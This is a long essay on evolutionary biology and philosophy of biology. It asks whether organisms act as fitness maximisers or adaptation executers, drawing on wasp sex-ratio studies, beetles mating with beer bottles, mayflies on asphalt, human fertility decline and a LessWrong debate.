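A male dung fly's best copulation time depends only weakly on what other males do. In 1967, W. D. Hamilton showed that a mother's best mixture of sons and daughters can depend heavily on what other mothers do. He considered species in which several mothers lay eggs in one patch, the offspring mate there, and only the mated daughters leave. Brothers then compete with each other for mates, which Hamilton called local mate competition.

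Counting a mother's offspring doesn't predict the sex ratio of her brood, because a mother who lays 20 eggs has 20 offspring whatever their sex. The model has to count grandchildren. These come from her daughters and from the females her sons fertilise, so we can score a mother by adding the sizes of the two groups.

Suppose two mothers share a patch and lay 20 eggs each. A mother's score is the number of her daughters plus the number of females her sons fertilise. If both have 10 sons and 10 daughters, each scores 20. If one has 5 sons and 15 daughters instead, the patch has 25 females and 15 males. Her sons are a third of the males, so together they fertilise 8.3 females on average, and her score rises to 23.3. Selection therefore favours having fewer sons until both mothers have 5, when each scores 30. A mother who then switched to 4 or 6 sons would score only 29.8.

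For any number of mothers *n*, let one mother make a fraction *x* of her eggs sons while the others make a fraction *y* sons. If all lay the same number of eggs, her score per egg is

*W* = (1 − *x*) + *x* × [(1 − *x*) + (*n* − 1)(1 − *y*)] / [*x* + (*n* − 1)*y*]

The first term counts her daughters. The second multiplies her sons by the number of females per male in the patch. To find the ratio at which no mother gains by changing, we differentiate *W* with respect to *x*, set the result to zero and put *x* = *y*. This gives (*n* − 1)(1 − *y*) = (*n* + 1)*y*, and therefore

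*y* = (*n* − 1)/2*n*

The predicted share of sons is 0.25 for two mothers, 0.4 for five, and close to 0.5 for many. For a lone mother the formula gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise her daughters.

Most tests use wasps, whose genetics change the numbers slightly. Wasp daughters develop from fertilised eggs and sons from unfertilised ones, so a mother can control the sex of an egg by releasing or withholding sperm. Mating between brothers and sisters makes daughters more closely related to their mothers but doesn't change the relatedness of sons, so selection favours even more daughters. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps’ simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, correct for this by multiplying the predicted share of sons by (4*n* − 2)/(4*n* − 1) when every patch has *n* mothers. The correction lowers the share from 0.25 to about 0.21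 for two mothers, and from 0.4 to about 0.38 for five.

### Tests on *Nasonia*

*Nasonia vitripennis* is a small wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. The males can't fly and mate where they emerge, much as Hamilton's model assumes. In 1980 the biologist John Werren extended the model to a mother who lays in a host that another wasp has already used. Suppose the first wasp left 30 daughters and 3 sons. By the simple score above, a second wasp with only 3 eggs to lay should make them all sons, who between them would fertilise 15 females on average. She should have 5 sons if she lays 10 eggs, and 7 if she lays 30. The University of Maryland's *Parasitoid Sex Ratios* also predicts that a second mother with a very small brood should have only sons.

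Werren's tests broadly supported these predictions. *Sperm Limitation Produces Male Biased Offspring Sex Ratios in the Wasp* (Holditch, Ochoa and colleagues, 2022) quotes Werren's report that the first mother's brood is strongly biased towards daughters whatever its size. The second mother lays a larger share of sons. According to Greeff and Kjellberg, she does this by laying at least seven sons before any daughters, whereas a first mother begins with at least three daughters. A second mother who stops early therefore has only sons, as the model predicts, without having to calculate anything.

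In *Sex Ratios under Asymmetrical Local Mate Competition*, Shuker, Pen and colleagues (2005) tried a harder case, in which two hosts lie side by side and the second mother may find that the first has already laid eggs in one of them. If the second mother lays in the fresh host, her offspring emerge after the first mother's. The first mother's sons stay nearby and mate with some of the second mother's daughters. The second mother's sons then compete with them as well as with each other, so an extra son takes fewer matings from his brothers. The model therefore predicts that she will lay more sons in the fresh host than if both hosts were fresh.

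The researchers gave 58 wasps two fresh hosts, 47 wasps one fresh and one used host, and 35 wasps two used hosts. The mothers that had used the hosts first came from a red-eyed strain, so the researchers could tell the two sets of offspring apart. As predicted, the second mothers laid more sons in a fresh host when the other host was used. A less obvious prediction was that a mother who lays in both hosts should put her sons in the used one, because they will emerge earlier and can mate with females from both hosts. Mothers who also laid in a fresh host did lay a larger share of sons in the used one, but the difference was small.

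The predicted proportions of sons were wrong, however. Shuker and colleagues used mating success they had measured in separate experiments to predict that 14% of the eggs in the fresh host would be sons when the mother laid only there. The wasps laid 25.6% sons (95% confidence interval 23.7% to 27.6%), which is about eight sons instead of four in a typical clutch of 31 eggs. Mothers that used both hosts were predicted to lay no sons in the fresh one, but they laid some.

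The model correctly predicted the direction of two changes that nobody would have guessed from watching a lone wasp. This is good evidence that it describes something real about the selection on these wasps, but it would be a poor guide to the number of sons.

A mother who behaves as though she were maximising her inclusive fitness should also have fewer sons when she shares a patch with her sister than when she shares it with strangers, because her sons would compete with their cousins. Shuker and colleagues note that experiments had not supported this prediction. Some wasps of another family, the Bethylidae, do respond to whether the other mothers are their sisters. Gardner and Hardy (2020) calculated how large this response should be in *Adjustment of sex allocation to co‐foundress number and kinship*. The same assumed goal can therefore predict behaviour well in one family of wasps and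 badly in another.

### Fig wasps and a simpler rule

Biologists have tested Hamilton's model most widely on the wasps that pollinate figs. A female enters a fig through a tiny opening and lays her eggs inside, where her offspring will mate. In many species she dies there, so researchers can count the mothers afterwards.

Hamilton's model predicts that the share of sons rises when more mothers are present. Greeff and Kjellberg reviewed 36 data sets from 25 species. The share fell with a second mother in only 2 of the 33 data sets that covered this case, so the model nearly always gets the direction right. But the share rises less than predicted, and on average is 1.5 percentage points too low with two mothers and 4.3 points too low with three.

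The wasps may not be responding to the number of mothers. In the species that researchers have examined, a female lays mostly sons first and then mostly daughters. Suppose a fig has room for 100 eggs, and every female lays 10 sons and then daughters until the fig is full. A lone mother's offspring are then 10% sons. Two mothers lay 50 eggs each, 10 of them sons, so 20% of the offspring are sons. With three mothers, 30% are sons. The corrected version of Hamilton's formula gives about 21% for two mothers and 30% for three, so wasps following this rule would come very close to those figures without counting the other mothers.

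Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, reached a similar conclusion from experiments in southern China. They attributed the rise in the share of sons to mothers interfering with each other's egg-laying, not to any adjustment of the sex ratio.

In other species, mothers do seem to respond to the presence of another female. Researchers have put a laying female in a fig with a companion that could not produce offspring, because they had either cut off the companion's egg-laying organ or irradiated her. In both species tested, the laying female had more sons than she would have had alone. The rule of laying sons first doesn't predict this, since the companion left no offspring to fill the fig. A wasp with a damaged companion may not behave normally, but this is the right kind of experiment because the two explanations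 predict different results.

Selection for reproductive success may still have shaped a fixed rule. Greeff and Kjellberg also use a calculation to explain why a rough rule might be good enough. In a population where every mother has equal numbers of sons and daughters, a lone mother with only 10% sons would have 80% higher fitness than the rest. Once most mothers have a biased ratio, adjusting it to the exact number of neighbours raises fitness much less.

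### Can an optimality model fail?

Critics complain that biologists can always rescue an optimality model by adding a constraint, such as poor information, whenever a prediction fails. The studies above give these critics plenty of examples. Shuker and colleagues suggest that their measurements might be biased, that the wasps might know too little about the first brood, or that the model might leave out something important. Greeff and Kjellberg discuss eleven possible reasons why fig wasps have too few sons, and dismiss only four as unlikely.

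Some dung flies mate away from dung, and the assumption of a reproductive goal can predict either shorter or longer matings there, depending on how males search for mates. According to Simmons and colleagues, these matings should be shorter than matings at the dung if males meet virgin females equally often in both places, because the female will probably mate again before she lays. But if some males specialise in mating away from dung, their matings may well be longer, because they may have to search for longer. In experiments, copulation lasted 10% longer without dung. This fits the second prediction, but a shorter time would have fitted the first, so the result does little to support the assumed goal until someone measures how males search.

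The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* distinguishes two kinds of adaptationist, who respond differently when a prediction fails. Empirical adaptationists believe that natural selection explains most traits almost by itself, so if a model doesn't fit, they blame the model and build another. Methodological adaptationists believe only that looking for adaptations first is the most efficient way to study a trait, so they can accept that selection had little to do with it. Empirical adaptationists can fairly be criticised if they never accept a misfit as evidence against their view.

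But every model of this kind needs constraints, because it has to specify the available options before it can predict the best one. A constraint added after a failed prediction should therefore be judged by whether other evidence supports it. There was such evidence for the dung flies, because researchers could see the path that the sperm took. The evidence is weaker for *Sclerodermus*, a genus of wasps whose broods remain extremely female-biased even when many mothers lay together. In *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition*, Lehtonen, Malabusini and colleagues (2023) revised the theory to allow some mothers to suppress others' production of sons. The observation that a few mothers seem to produce most of the males gives this constraint some support, but the suppression itself has yet to be confirmed.

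The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober proposed a stricter test in 1994. Under their test, a trait counts as the best available only if a model based on selection alone predicts its value accurately and fits different individuals equally well. A rival model that includes other influences, such as chance or genetic constraints, must also do worse on one of these points. They searched the literature and found only four studies with the required information on accuracy and individual differences.

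The condition about individuals matters because a population's average can match the prediction even when no individual does. If half the mothers have 10% sons and half have 40%, the average is 25%, the figure Hamilton's basic formula gives for two mothers. Most fig wasp studies report only averages, which is one reason Orzack doubted that they showed optimal behaviour.

Requiring an exact match would also be unreasonable. Greeff and Kjellberg consider a fig with two mothers who lay 210 eggs each, where the best number of sons for each mother is 45. A mother who has between 42 and 48 sons loses at most a thousandth of her fitness. The best number changes by about one when the mothers' broods differ in size by a tenth. A deviation of two sons is therefore weak evidence against the model, but a deviation that greatly reduced the animal's fitness would be strong evidence.

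It also matters whether the animal's ancestors faced the situation often enough for selection to shape a response. Greeff and Kjellberg argue that when females of a wasp species never share figs with relatives, evidence that they ignore their sisters does not refute the theory. Excluding such a species is reasonable if researchers identify it before the experiment. But the critics are right if researchers look for reasons why the situation was unusual only after the wasps fail to behave as predicted.

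A particular model fails if all its inputs were fixed beforehand and its prediction still falls well outside the observed range. By this standard, the model of *Nasonia* with two hosts failed, although it predicted the right directions. The broader assumption that an animal acts as though it aimed to reproduce would fail if such models kept getting even the direction wrong in familiar situations where mistakes greatly reduced reproductive success, and if a model without the assumption did better. For instance, if most fig wasps had fewer sons when other females laid eggs in the same fig, biologists would have had to give up Hamilton's explanation. Any of those 33 data sets could have shown a result like this.

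### What the goal adds to a list of drives

Instead of assuming a reproductive goal, a biologist could list what an animal is known to seek, avoid and respond to. For a female *Nasonia*, the list might include looking for fly pupae, preferring fresh ones, and laying eggs. This list would correctly predict which host she chooses. In Shuker and colleagues' experiment, of the 20 mothers that had a choice between a fresh and a used host and laid in only one, 19 picked the fresh one. But biologists couldn't use the list to predict how many sons and daughters she would have until someone had counted them, and they would have to add to it each time they arranged the hosts differently. By assuming a goal, the researchers could work out what to look for before they did the experiment.

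Assuming a reproductive goal can also explain when a drive appears. Female dung flies store enough sperm to fertilise at least four clutches, but they mate again each time they come to lay. Immediately after laying, they shake males off. A list of drives could record this change, but it would look arbitrary. Parker worked out that resisting wastes time for a female who still has eggs to lay, because one male after another will harass her unless a mate is guarding her. At the usual density of males, mating saves her about 50 minutes per visit. Once she has finished laying, she can leave, so she has no reason to mate.

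For other predictions, knowing the mechanism is much more useful. A *Nasonia* mother needs sperm to produce daughters, and she can run out. Holditch and colleagues gave each of 12 mated females up to six hosts in succession and found that the share of sons rose as the females used more hosts, although nothing about their competitors had changed. A biologist who knew about the sperm supply would expect this, but one who knew only the assumed goal might look for some advantage in having more sons late in life. Sperm depletion could matter in the wild too, where researchers have found that as many as 18% of females have no sperm left.

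A mechanism also determines which circumstances an animal can respond to. In the fig wasp *Blastophaga nipponica*, the first mother to enter a fig responds to a second one that enters within half an hour, but not to one that enters four hours later. Another fig wasp, *Ceratosolen galili*, sometimes shares figs with *Ceratosolen arabicus*. Males of the two species don't compete with each other, so a *C. galili* mother should ignore the other species when she lays her eggs, but she changes her sex ratio as though her sons had new rivals. The reproductive goal predicts the wrong behaviour here, but anyone who knew that she responds to other wasps regardless of species would have correctly predicted what she does.

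## What organisms do when their surroundings change

Males of an Australian beetle try to mate with beer bottles, and mayflies lay their eggs on dry roads. These insects behave much as their ancestors did, but people have changed their surroundings, so the behaviour no longer leads to offspring. Some researchers conclude that organisms only carry out routines that helped their ancestors reproduce. Others think that organisms still behave as if they aimed to reproduce, and that these insects are mistaken about the world.

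### Adaptation executers

The first view gets its usual name from the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, who wrote in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that organisms are "best thought of" as adaptation executers rather than fitness maximisers. An adaptation, in this sense, is a mechanism that spread because it helped ancestors and their relatives to reproduce. Selection builds such mechanisms over many generations, and they produce behaviour in response to what the animal senses. Selection can't adjust an individual animal's behaviour to a particular situation.

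Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. A researcher who thinks people maximise fitness will ask how the salt increases Susan's fitness. They would instead ask which mechanisms make people like salt, and how well those mechanisms matched the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. That question has an answer even if the salt is bad for Susan.

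The primatologist Robin Dunbar had suggested that the variety of social behaviour within a species comes from one underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". The biologist Austin Hughes had called explaining present behaviour by past advantages a very weak method. In an earlier paper, *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) replied that the fit between behaviour and present conditions needs explaining. If foraging animals roughly follow the marginal value theorem, for example, something in them must make them do so, and it evolved in the past. The behaviour will keep suiting the animal only while the present resembles that past in the relevant ways.

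The anthropologist Donald Symons (1990) similarly argued in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that a trait is an adaptation only if its design helped it to outcompete the alternatives, so the number of children someone has is not a measure of Darwinian fitness. These arguments are compatible with the optimality models that biologists used to study dung flies and wasps. Tooby and Cosmides accept fitness maximising as a thought experiment or a guide to model building, as long as researchers remember it is a metaphor.

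A brain can contain goals such as "stay warm" or "protect your infant", but Tooby and Cosmides thought that "maximize your fitness" was probably impossible to build into any computational system. One difficulty is that an animal can feel whether it is keeping warm, but would have to wait years to find out whether eating a particular apple had increased its inclusive fitness. Even then, it couldn't separate the apple's effect from that of everything else it had done.

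Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks an organism could in principle have inclusive fitness as its goal. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, he imagines an organism born with that goal and the knowledge that fatty food usually promotes it. If fatty food became harmful, the organism could learn this and stop eating it. Evolution didn't produce such organisms because it can't redesign a brain from scratch. For millions of years before any brain could plan far ahead, animals' brains rewarded behavior that tended to lead to reproduction, such as eating and sex. When planning evolved, animals used it to get those same rewards.

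Yudkowsky's argument is stronger here. A chess program can't work out every consequence of a move either, but it can estimate which positions are promising, and a computer could roughly estimate future descendants in the same way. The difficulty of the calculation explains why selection is unlikely to have produced such a goal, but doesn't make the goal impossible.

### Taste, and Tyler's reply

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* popularised the phrase "adaptation executers". Fifty thousand years ago, a taste for sugar and fat led people to scarce calories. Ancestors who liked sugar ate more fruit and left more children. People in rich countries still have the same tastes, but they can buy ice cream, which has more sugar, fat and salt than anything their ancestors ate. A fondness for chocolate may now make someone overweight, so they get fewer dates and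 have fewer children.

Yudkowsky compares taste buds to a screwdriver. Its designer meant it to turn cross-head screws, but that purpose was in the designer's mind, so the screwdriver won't change shape to fit a slotted screw. Taste buds likewise don't adjust to keep serving the purpose that explains why they exist. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* argues that if taste aimed at fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

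Tyler, who claimed two years later that organisms aim to reproduce, objected in the comments that the essay confused how a system works with what it does. He argued that organisms maximise their fitness by executing adaptations, just as Deep Blue tries to win at chess by executing instructions. In his view, organisms maximise their *expected* fitness, and nobody had ever thought that they succeed in maximising their actual fitness. Their expectations can be wrong. A plant, for instance, mostly "expects" the world to be like the one its ancestors lived in.

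Another reader asked what "expected" could mean for an organism that never thinks about fitness. Tyler answered that an organism can be described as maximising expected fitness if it behaves roughly as an expected-fitness maximiser would, given the same inputs.

Tyler is right that the two descriptions can both be true, since one is proximate and the other ultimate. But as the other reader noticed, the comparison with Deep Blue is weak in one respect. Deep Blue's program scores positions by how good they are for winning, so it can cope with a position that nobody has ever played. Taste buds don't score foods by their effect on the number of descendants, so they can't detect when sugar no longer helps an organism reproduce.

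### Beetles and beer bottles

In the early 1980s, the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found a male jewel beetle trying to mate with a brown beer bottle beside a road in Western Australia. According to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), they set out four bottles on open ground, and two of them attracted beetles within 30 minutes. Six males mounted the bottles in total, and each stayed until the researchers removed him. One male stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals.

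The bottles were dry and the males didn't gather at the open end, so beer was not the attraction. Female jewel beetles are large, golden brown and covered with dimples. The bottles were even larger and similar in colour, with small bumps around the base that reflected light much as the dimples do. Gwynne told Live Science, in *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* (2011), that males had evolved to prefer the largest brown female they could find, because larger females carry more eggs. Ecologists call this an evolutionary trap, in which an animal follows a cue that used to lead to something good but now leads to something useless or harmful.

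A bottle may also attract males more strongly than a real female does. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus. Around 1950, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen studied herring gull chicks, which beg for food by pecking at their parent's bill. The chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Their response depends on a few features, and an object can have more of those features than any real parent.

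Four bottles couldn't show which feature attracts the beetles. In *Beetle gloss is a cue of conspecifics, but only in sunny conditions*, Franklin, Young and colleagues (2026) tested one candidate, gloss, on another Australian jewel beetle, *Temognatha bonvouloirii*. They put out 16 pairs of blue traps near flowering eucalyptus trees. Each pair had one trap with glossy varnish and one with matte, and the researchers swapped their positions. In sunshine, they estimated that a glossy trap had a 51% chance of catching at least one male during a session and a matte trap had a 14% chance. Under cloud, when gloss is hard to see, the chances were 0.6% for glossy traps and 6% for matte ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Total catches in sunshine were much closer, at 62 beetles in the glossy traps and 54 in the matte ones, which suggests that a few matte traps caught many beetles.

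The researchers also stuck painted resin beetles to the trees. Glossy models attracted an average of 1.3 beetles in ten minutes, and matte ones attracted 0.6. The attracted beetles tried to mate in 55% of the encounters, and gloss made no detectable difference to this rate. So gloss seems to attract males, while some other feature, perhaps colour, determines whether they try to mate.

Franklin and colleagues think reflections probably explain the beetles' attraction to beer bottles too. If so, bottles should attract fewer beetles on cloudy days. This prediction doesn't follow just from assuming that a male wants offspring, or even that he wants a female. In another possible test, reported by KUNC, brewers made the bottles smooth and the beetles lost interest. But Gwynne told Live Science that the researchers had been unable to confirm that the brewery changed its bottles because of their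 work.

The assumed reproductive goal still explains which sex makes these mistakes. Gwynne had never heard of a female making one. Sperm takes little energy to produce, so a male loses little by sometimes courting the wrong object, while a female invests much more in each reproductive attempt.

### Mayflies and shiny surfaces

Mayflies have to lay their eggs in water. They find it by the horizontally polarised light it reflects, whose waves vibrate mostly from side to side. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, reported that asphalt reflects light with similar polarisation and attracts swarms of mayflies, which mate there and lay eggs that then die.

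Street lamps can make the trap worse. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* describes observations of mayflies at a bridge over the Danube in the summers of 2012 and 2013. Females fly upstream along the band of polarised light from the river, and the bridge interrupts it. Huge numbers laid their eggs on the road. Earlier observers had recorded 1.5 million mayflies in one night on another lit road, where egg-laying adults formed a dense layer about a centimetre thick.

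Several experiments have varied the surface or the light to find out what the insects respond to. Farkas, Száz and colleagues (2016) argue in *Mayflies are least attracted to vertical polarization* that attraction to horizontally polarised light normally keeps mayflies over open water, because light from the edges of a river or lake is not horizontally polarised. *Unexpected Attraction of Polarotactic Water-Leaving Insects to Matt Black Car Surfaces* reports an experiment with painted metal plates on a road beside a creek, in which black paint still attracted insects when it had no shine.

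A coating with a texture copied from rose petals did much better. For *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution*, researchers set out three surfaces, each 50 cm square, on a creekside road in 2019: one with the petal texture, one with the same texture under glass, and one of smooth black plastic. They rearranged the surfaces every 14 minutes so that position would not affect the result. According to the paper's title, the coating nearly eliminated the light pollution that harms these insects. Assuming only that mayflies want water would have given researchers no reason to try a petal texture on a solar panel.

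### Could the false-belief reading be refuted?

Tyler could describe the male beetle as wanting offspring and believing that the bottle is a female. This predicts that the beetle will mount the bottle, but so does the hypothesis that it mounts anything large, brown and shiny. We can tell the two apart by finding out what would make the beetle stop. An agent that wanted offspring would revise its belief when the "female" turned out to be made of glass, but the beetles stayed with the bottles. Tyler could answer that a beetle isn't clever enough to draw that conclusion. That may be true, but each such answer brings the description of the beetle's beliefs closer to a list of the cues it responds to.

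The false-belief reading can be refuted only if someone specifies the beliefs before looking at the behaviour. Tyler suggested doing this by assuming that organisms expect the world their ancestors lived in. An animal would then count against the theory if it regularly did something that would also have reduced its ancestors' fitness. But this version makes nearly the same predictions as Tooby and Cosmides's view, since both imply that animals do what used to work. It also doesn't determine what an animal will take a new object for. Ancestral Australia contained both female beetles and brown stones, and only the beetle's mechanisms determine whether it takes a bottle for a female or a stone.

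If the observer chooses the belief after seeing what the organism does, any behaviour will fit. A commenter told Tyler that a theory that can explain people who choose not to have children could explain anything. Tyler replied that injury, illness and misconceptions cause exceptions to any such rule. That reply is reasonable if the exceptions are rare or there is independent evidence of a misconception.

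Such evidence is easier to get from people than from beetles, because people can report what they believe. Couples who use condoms to avoid having a child correctly believe that condoms prevent pregnancy, so their behaviour does not come from a mistake about its consequences. Tyler could say that the sex drive, rather than the person, "expects" sex to produce children, but this only redescribes a mechanism that evolved before contraception.

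Tyler made the better argument that contraception might not reduce fitness at all. It lets parents have fewer children and give more to each, which might leave them with more descendants in the long run. Unlike the appeal to mistaken expectations, this can be tested with family records.

### The fall in human fertility

The United Nations estimates that women worldwide would have about 2.3 children each at 2024 birth rates, down from 3.3 at 1990 rates. A population with low mortality needs about 2.1 to replace itself. South Korea's rate in 2024 was 0.75. Most low-fertility populations are much richer than their ancestors were and lose very few children, so they could raise more.

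Richer people within a population often have fewer children too. In *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, Chilean women past childbearing age had 2.7 children on average, and those with a higher socioeconomic position had fewer.

The review *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares several evolutionary explanations. Under the "adaptive lag" hypothesis, which is close to Yudkowsky's account, selection gave people a desire for sex but did not shape their minds to choose the best family size, and contraception then separated sex from reproduction. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposes that people evolved to strive for status and wealth, and to limit their families where necessary, because for most of human history status and wealth helped their children survive and reproduce. In his account, parents in a modern economy have few children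 because they can spend almost without limit on each child's education, even though nearly all children would survive without that spending.

These explanations can both be partly true, but contraceptive technology alone can't explain why families became smaller. Fertility fell in much of Europe long before the contraceptive pill, so many couples must already have wanted smaller families. A third hypothesis, unlike the first two, is that having a small family is a way of having more descendants, because inherited wealth eventually allows them to outnumber the descendants of a large family.

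### Do small families pay off later?

In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested the third hypothesis on 13,672 people born in Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They used national registers to find all these people's descendants born by the end of 2009. Cohort members had 1.7 children on average, and those who had any children had 2.3 on average. The youngest women were already about 35 when Sweden approved the pill in 1964.

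Small families did improve their descendants' education and income. People from families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families of seven or more. They were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. The advantages were largest in families that were already well off, and smaller advantages were still detectable among the original parents' great-grandchildren.

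But the descendants of small families did not have more children. To measure long-term success, the researchers estimated how many more children each living descendant would have and weighted this number by the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member. Suppose a woman has one living child, who will have 0.4 more children on average, and two young grandchildren, who will have 1.8 each. Her score is ½ × 0.4 + 2 × ¼ × 1.8 = 1.1.

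Goodman and colleagues found that the score rose in an almost straight line with the number of children, even at the high end, with a correlation of 0.84. If small families eventually led to more descendants, people with a moderate number of children would have had the highest scores. The family size that would have produced the most descendants was far above the average of 1.7.

This is strong evidence against Tyler's defence of contraception, at least for Sweden, but it isn't conclusive, because the researchers couldn't assign family sizes at random. People who had many children may have been healthier or passed on a stronger desire for children, so the line doesn't show exactly what another child would have done for a particular couple. Four generations might also be too few, although the advantages of small families were shrinking with each generation.

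Later research has mostly refined these findings. Lawson, Makoli and Goodman (2013), in *Sibling Configuration Predicts Individual and Descendant Socioeconomic Success*, returned to the Swedish data to ask whether the disadvantage of having many siblings depends on their sex and relative age. A student thesis by Pehlivanoglu (2022) cites a 2016 Icelandic study by Robert Lynch, in which the children of parents with more offspring had shorter lives and lower fitness. But that result doesn't show that parents with fewer children end up with more grandchildren. Six siblings who average 1.5 children each give their parents nine grandchildren, while two siblings who average 2.5 give theirs only five.

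Tooby, Cosmides and Symons would add that counting children in modern Sweden measures present selection and can't show what human minds evolved to do. But the Uppsala data are still the right kind of evidence for testing Tyler's suggestion, which was about the effects of contraception now.

### Where people's behaviour does track fitness

People's choices correspond better to reproductive success in societies more like those of their ancestors. Goodman and colleagues cite studies of various pre-industrial societies in which richer or higher-status men had more children. There is also some evidence, though researchers dispute it, that family sizes in such societies are close to those that leave the most descendants.

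*When fecundity does not equal fitness* uses church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern health care. Women who had more children tended to have children who did less well at surviving and reproducing. A parent who limited births in such conditions might therefore lose little or no fitness.

Among the !Kung people of the Kalahari Desert, mothers in areas with many predators carry their children for longer and so conceive the next child later, according to the review *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*. We would expect this delay under a rule that weighs the next child against the survival of the last one, but not under a rule of always having another child as soon as possible.

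Even in Uppsala, members of the cohort from high-status families had more children than those from low-status families. The difference was larger among men, mainly because low-status men were more likely to have no children. The reproductive advantage of high status disappeared in the next generation. In the generation after that, descendants of high-status families had fewer children by 2009, largely because they started later.

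This is what Tooby and Cosmides's account predicts. People want status, sex and healthy children in both settings, and these wants lead to more descendants where children's survival still depends on wealth. Someone who assumed only that people maximise fitness would have expected families to grow as food and medicine improved.

### The dispute over humans as fitness maximisers

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, the AI researcher Nate Soares (2022) thought it should be uncontroversial that people trade their genetic success against other things. Soares was interested in what this implies about AI, but many replies were about people.

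In one of Soares's thought experiments, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food, without making you less attractive to partners. A fitness maximiser would accept, but Soares would refuse. Soares also doubted that parents who love their children would stop loving them if the children somehow no longer had genomes.

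Not everyone shared these intuitions. The commenter Pasha Kamyshev would consider giving up the enjoyment of visual beauty for ten extra children and the resources to raise them well. Martin Randall objected that such questions can't settle the matter, because even a fitness maximiser would say no, since saying yes would make them seem strange and so reduce their chances of reproducing. Randall is right that answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, but a theory that predicts refusal, whether sincere or not, needs support from what people do.

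Sperm banks provide that kind of evidence. A man who wanted as many genetic children as possible should be willing to pay a sperm bank to take his sperm, but sperm banks pay donors, as the commenter TekhneMakre pointed out. Randall replied that the banks accept only 1% to 10% of applicants, that customers pass over many of these, and that the rules for donors make it harder to find a partner. This explains why few men become donors, but not why so few try. Ben Pace made a similar argument about women, who could in principle have far more genetic children than any woman in history by paying others to carry their eggs. Shoshannah Tekofsky answered that society would condemn anyone who tried, and that the children might suffer for it.

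Tekofsky gave the fullest defence of the opposing view, citing acquaintances who made all their major decisions with the number and quality of their children in mind, and describing humans as mediocre maximisers whose surroundings are changing unusually fast. Tekofsky predicted that as contraception spreads, people who want children for their own sake will have more of them, so later generations may want children more strongly. The commenter tailcalled accepted this prediction but noted that, by making it, Tekofsky had conceded the point about people alive now.

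Part of the disagreement was about what the word "optimiser" means. Tekofsky counted someone as an optimiser even if they knew the best action but were too frightened to take it, because fear limits the available options. By that standard, any competing desire could also count as a limit on a person's options, and everyone would be a maximiser of everything. Tekofsky later withdrew an essay defending this position and thanked the commenters for explaining the different definitions.

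The commenter Rob Bensinger proposed a more useful test. Suppose parents could have more grandchildren by making their children poorer and less happy. Parents who cared only about fitness would be strongly tempted to do it, while those who wanted happy children as well as many descendants would find the idea repellent. Most parents would surely find it repellent, which suggests that their concern for their children is not just a means to having descendants.

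### Is fitness what selection aims at?

Both sides of the dispute about whether humans inherited fitness as a goal assume that natural selection was directed at it. Some critics reject this assumption. They argue that selection favours particular traits in particular places, such as long fur in a cold climate and short fur in a warm one, so it has no single target trait or goal. In their view, fitness only measures how strongly selection favours those traits.

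*Concepts of fitness and selection* considers four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each of them. Biologists can therefore state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. For instance, the calculation about brown and green beetles needed only the numbers of offspring and the fact that offspring resemble their parents.

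Defenders of the idea that selection aims at fitness reply that the favoured traits spread for a common reason. Long fur spreads in the cold and short fur in the heat because, in each case, the animals that have it leave more offspring. Knowing this lets a biologist predict which way fur length will change when the climate does, which would not be possible from just a list of the traits that selection favoured in the past.

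Both sides can be right, because a quantity can help predict change without being anyone's aim, as height does for a rock rolling downhill. The objection does rule out describing modern humans as creatures that have abandoned the purpose evolution gave them. People still have most of the desires that selection favoured in their ancestors. Where there was no reliable contraception or long, expensive schooling, those desires were enough to produce large families.

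## Whether a goal must be represented inside the organism or machine

Most people want sex, status and healthy children, but few want as many descendants as possible. Tyler thought it made little difference whether a brain contains the goal of reproducing, as long as the organism acts as if it had that goal. Whether Tyler is right depends on what makes something goal-directed. Some theorists look only at how a system behaves, while others require a program inside it or an inner state that represents the outcome.

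### Purpose as a pattern of behaviour

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) considered only a system's inputs and outputs so that one analysis would cover both animals and machines. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final state, in which the system reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its behaviour isn't purposeful in this sense because its hands don't move towards a final position. Nor is a gun's, since a gun can be fired at random as well as at a target. A torpedo that homes in on a ship behaves purposefully because it steers by signals from the ship.

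The torpedo uses negative feedback: it detects how far off course it is and turns to reduce the error. If it turns too sharply, it overshoots, overcorrects the other way, and may swing more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that a healthy cerebellum keeps the feedback under control, so their analysis of outward behaviour led to a hypothesis about the brain.

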